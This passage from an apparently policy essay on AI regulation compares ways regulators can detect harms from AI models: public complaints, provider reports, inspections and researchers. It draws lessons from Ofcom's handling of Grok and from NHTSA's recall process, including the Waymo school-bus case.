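Ofcom did arrange follow-up in a separate matter, X's handling of hate and terrorist content, on which X now sends it quarterly reports. The first showed faster reviews of reported posts, but Ofcom still had doubts about how well X took down illegal ones, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. A company can easily speed up its reviews without removing more illegal posts, so a regulator needs to measure harm as well as procedure. For Grok, the regulator could pay researchers to repeat the January counts every month with the same definitions, and test the app and website with its own accounts.

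So far, complaints, public counts and political pressure have brought the fastest corrections, months or years before any formal finding. They worked in Grok's case because its images appeared on X, where anyone could collect them. If Grok had sent the images only to the users who asked for them, outsiders could not have counted them, and many of the people in the photos would never have known about them.

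### What several channels catch together

Together, the channels catch the most harms when they fail for different reasons. In an invented example, complaints catch 30% of harms, researchers 20% and inspectors 10%. The channels are independent, meaning a harm missed by one is no more or less likely to be missed by the others.

Complaints miss 70% of harms, researchers miss 80% of those, and inspectors miss 90% of what remains. Together, the three channels miss 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 50.4% of harms, so they catch 49.6%. This is less than the sum of their separate catch rates (30% + 20% + 10% = 60%) because some harms turn up in more than one channel.

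Now suppose that half of all harms leave no trace that any channel can detect. To keep catching 30%, 20% and 10% of all harms, the channels must catch 60%, 40% and 20% of the traceable half. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 19.2% of that half and catch 80.8% of it, or 40.4% of all harms. Each channel catches the same share of harms as before, but their catches overlap more.

This is likely when every channel relies on the provider's logs, as published totals, inspections and vetted researchers' datasets mostly do. If half the harms are not logged, such channels could catch at most half of them, however many channels there are.

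The table shows what happens if a regulator adds a fourth channel, which also catches 10% of all harms.

| Channels | Share of all harms caught |
|---|---|
| Three channels, every harm leaves a trace | 49.6% |
| Three channels that use the same logs, half of harms unlogged | 40.4% |
| The same three plus a fourth that uses those logs | 42.3% |
| The same three plus a fourth that catches logged and unlogged harms equally | 46.4% |

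The fourth channel adds about three times as much if it does not depend on the logs as it does if it depends on them. A regulator with money for one more source should therefore prefer hospital records, advice centres or surveys of affected people to another dataset from the provider, even if the provider's data are tidier. In one real case, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim's disclosure and not from its own monitoring.

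Shared logs can also make monitoring look better than it is. Suppose inspectors find 300 of 1,000 harms and researchers independently find 200. About 60 harms should appear on both lists, and an analyst can use these three figures to estimate the total as 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. But if both groups rely on the same logs and half the harms are unlogged, the overlap will be about 120, and the same calculation gives 500. The analyst would conclude that inspectors catch 60% of harms when the true figure is 30%.

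Overlap still has some value because a second channel can confirm what the first one found. A complaint that matches a log entry is much stronger evidence than either alone. Channels should cover the same events to prove a known harm, but different events to find unknown harms.

### What car recalls can teach

For decades, US vehicle safety regulators have used owners' complaints to find defects and get them fixed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the complaints in a searchable database, and its staff look for patterns in them and in the injury and warranty data that manufacturers must submit. When they find one, they can open a preliminary evaluation and later upgrade it to an engineering analysis, with more tests and demands for data. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and offer a free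 repair. Most recalls are formally voluntary, but NHTSA can order one, and it can open a "recall query" if a repair doesn't seem to have worked.

A recent case shows how this works for self-driving cars. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an evaluation of Waymo's driverless taxis after a media report, with video, of one driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By early December the school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its buses to count about 20 similar violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo then recalled just over 3,000 vehicles for a software update that it had already installed by mid-November. The district reported more violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, began its own investigation.

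The mandatory reporting channel was little help here. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, but that requirement does not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without crashing. The bus cameras, which neither Waymo nor NHTSA controlled, recorded the near misses and showed that the first fix had not fully worked.

Regulators of AI models could copy several parts of this system with little change. They could publish complaints with personal details removed, and announce each investigation when it opens so that other people with the same problem know where to send evidence. They could require a provider to describe its remedy and the date it took effect. They could also reopen a case when new reports suggest the remedy failed, as NHTSA does, without having to prove the original fault again.

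Other parts would be harder to transfer. Every car has an identification number, but complaints about chatbots often don't even name the model. Providers could fix much of this by showing a version code in each conversation, and deployers by printing one on decision letters. It is also easier to write a clear rule about stopping for a school bus with its stop sign out than about most chatbot harms. Crashes and traffic violations happen in public, where police officers, passengers and cameras may record them.

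Recalls also work differently for AI models. Waymo could update all its taxis because it runs them, but a model may be built into thousands of products, and no one can recall copies of a model whose weights have been published. A provider that hosts its model can change it for everyone within hours, which is faster than repairing cars. But an untested fix can reach millions of people just as quickly, so after a fix, staff should watch for new kinds of complaint as well as the original one.

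### Trade-offs between the channels

The table compares the four channels in their usual form. Particular schemes can do better or worse.

| | Publication by providers | Reports from users and affected people | Inspection by regulators | Researchers and outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow; the provider picks the date | Hours or days, if someone reads them | Days for a first question, often years for a decision | Days for public data, months for private data |
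| Depth | Shallow: mostly totals | Detailed on one event, weak on its cause | Deepest: logs, internal tests, the model itself | Deep, on one question at a time |
| Coverage | A whole service, but only what the provider measures | Any product or harm that people notice | A few companies | Usually one service or model per project |
| Privacy | Little risk from totals for large groups | Reports may name other people | Officials may read private conversations | Strangers may read private conversations |
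| Security | Details may help attackers | A report may contain a working attack | Risk of exposing weights or code | Risk of leaked attacks and company secrets |
| Cost | Low, and the provider pays | Low per report, high if thousands arrive | High for both sides | High for researchers; staff time for the provider |
| Independence | None | High, unless the provider runs the channel | High in law, though inspectors rely on company records | Varies; the provider often controls access |
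| Ease of manipulation | Easy: the provider chooses the figures | Easy for organised campaigns | Harder: false answers can bring fines | Moderate: the provider can favour friendly researchers or supply a skewed sample |

Some weaknesses matter less when another channel covers them. Complaints are easy to fake, but an inspector can check a sample against the logs. A provider can choose flattering figures, but this is riskier if researchers may soon test the same claim. The shortage of specialists is harder to offset, because deep inspections and careful research both need them. Inspectors and researchers should therefore use user reports, which take less specialist time to gather, to choose what to examine.

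### Where a small regulator should begin

Few authorities have Ofcom's resources, and a national AI regulator might have five staff. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told members of parliament in October 2026 that online safety had added 450 people to its staff (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

Those five would probably do best to start with reports from the public. Two people could read and sort them, one could try to reproduce the faults from ordinary accounts, one could question providers, and a lawyer could handle formal powers and handovers to other authorities. If a report takes 20 minutes to sort, two people can sort about 40 a day. That should be enough in normal weeks if they group reports by event. The office would also need a standard letter telling providers to preserve logs, ready to send on the day a pattern appears.

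Reports suit a small office because they show where harm is happening even if providers don't cooperate. They can also help a regulator with weak powers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that authorities could use their existing powers to deal with many of the risks that a reporting system uncovers, perhaps without any new AI law. For example, a consumer agency could take action over a misleading chatbot, and a medical regulator could do so over a faulty diagnostic tool.

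Critics of this approach can point out that reports come from people who notice harm and know where to complain. A small office that follows these reports may spend its year on rude chatbots and miss a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants. The critics would instead choose the three or four most widely used or most dangerous products and demand test results, logs and lists of changes from the companies. This plan is better for an authority that supervises only a few very capable models, because the first complaint about a catastrophic fault could come too late. An office responsible for hundreds of products would have to guess in advance which ones are harmful, and a single inspection that a company contests could occupy all five staff.

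Cheshire's reason for writing rules first is that "until you have the code you cannot measure the response against it". A clear standard also protects companies from arbitrary decisions. But Ofcom spent a year and a half on codes of practice, while the Grok images appeared within days, and many of the complaints concerned acts that were already illegal. A small regulator can start with harms where the law is clear and use the reports it receives to decide which codes to write.

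Others prefer cooperation to investigation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) includes a section on the benefits of supervising AI by engaging with companies. A conversation before launch takes little effort and can prevent harm that a later complaint couldn't undo. It works less well with a company that doesn't want to cooperate. Vergnolle cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and X's risk reports gave no indication that Grok needed a safety team.

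A regulator that begins with user reports can guard against their main weakness by reserving one day a week to look for harms that nobody has reported. It could use that day to test a product picked at random or to ask an advice centre what its clients have stopped complaining about. After a year, it could compare what the reports and the weekly checks had found. If the checks had turned up more serious faults, it should move staff from handling reports to inspections.
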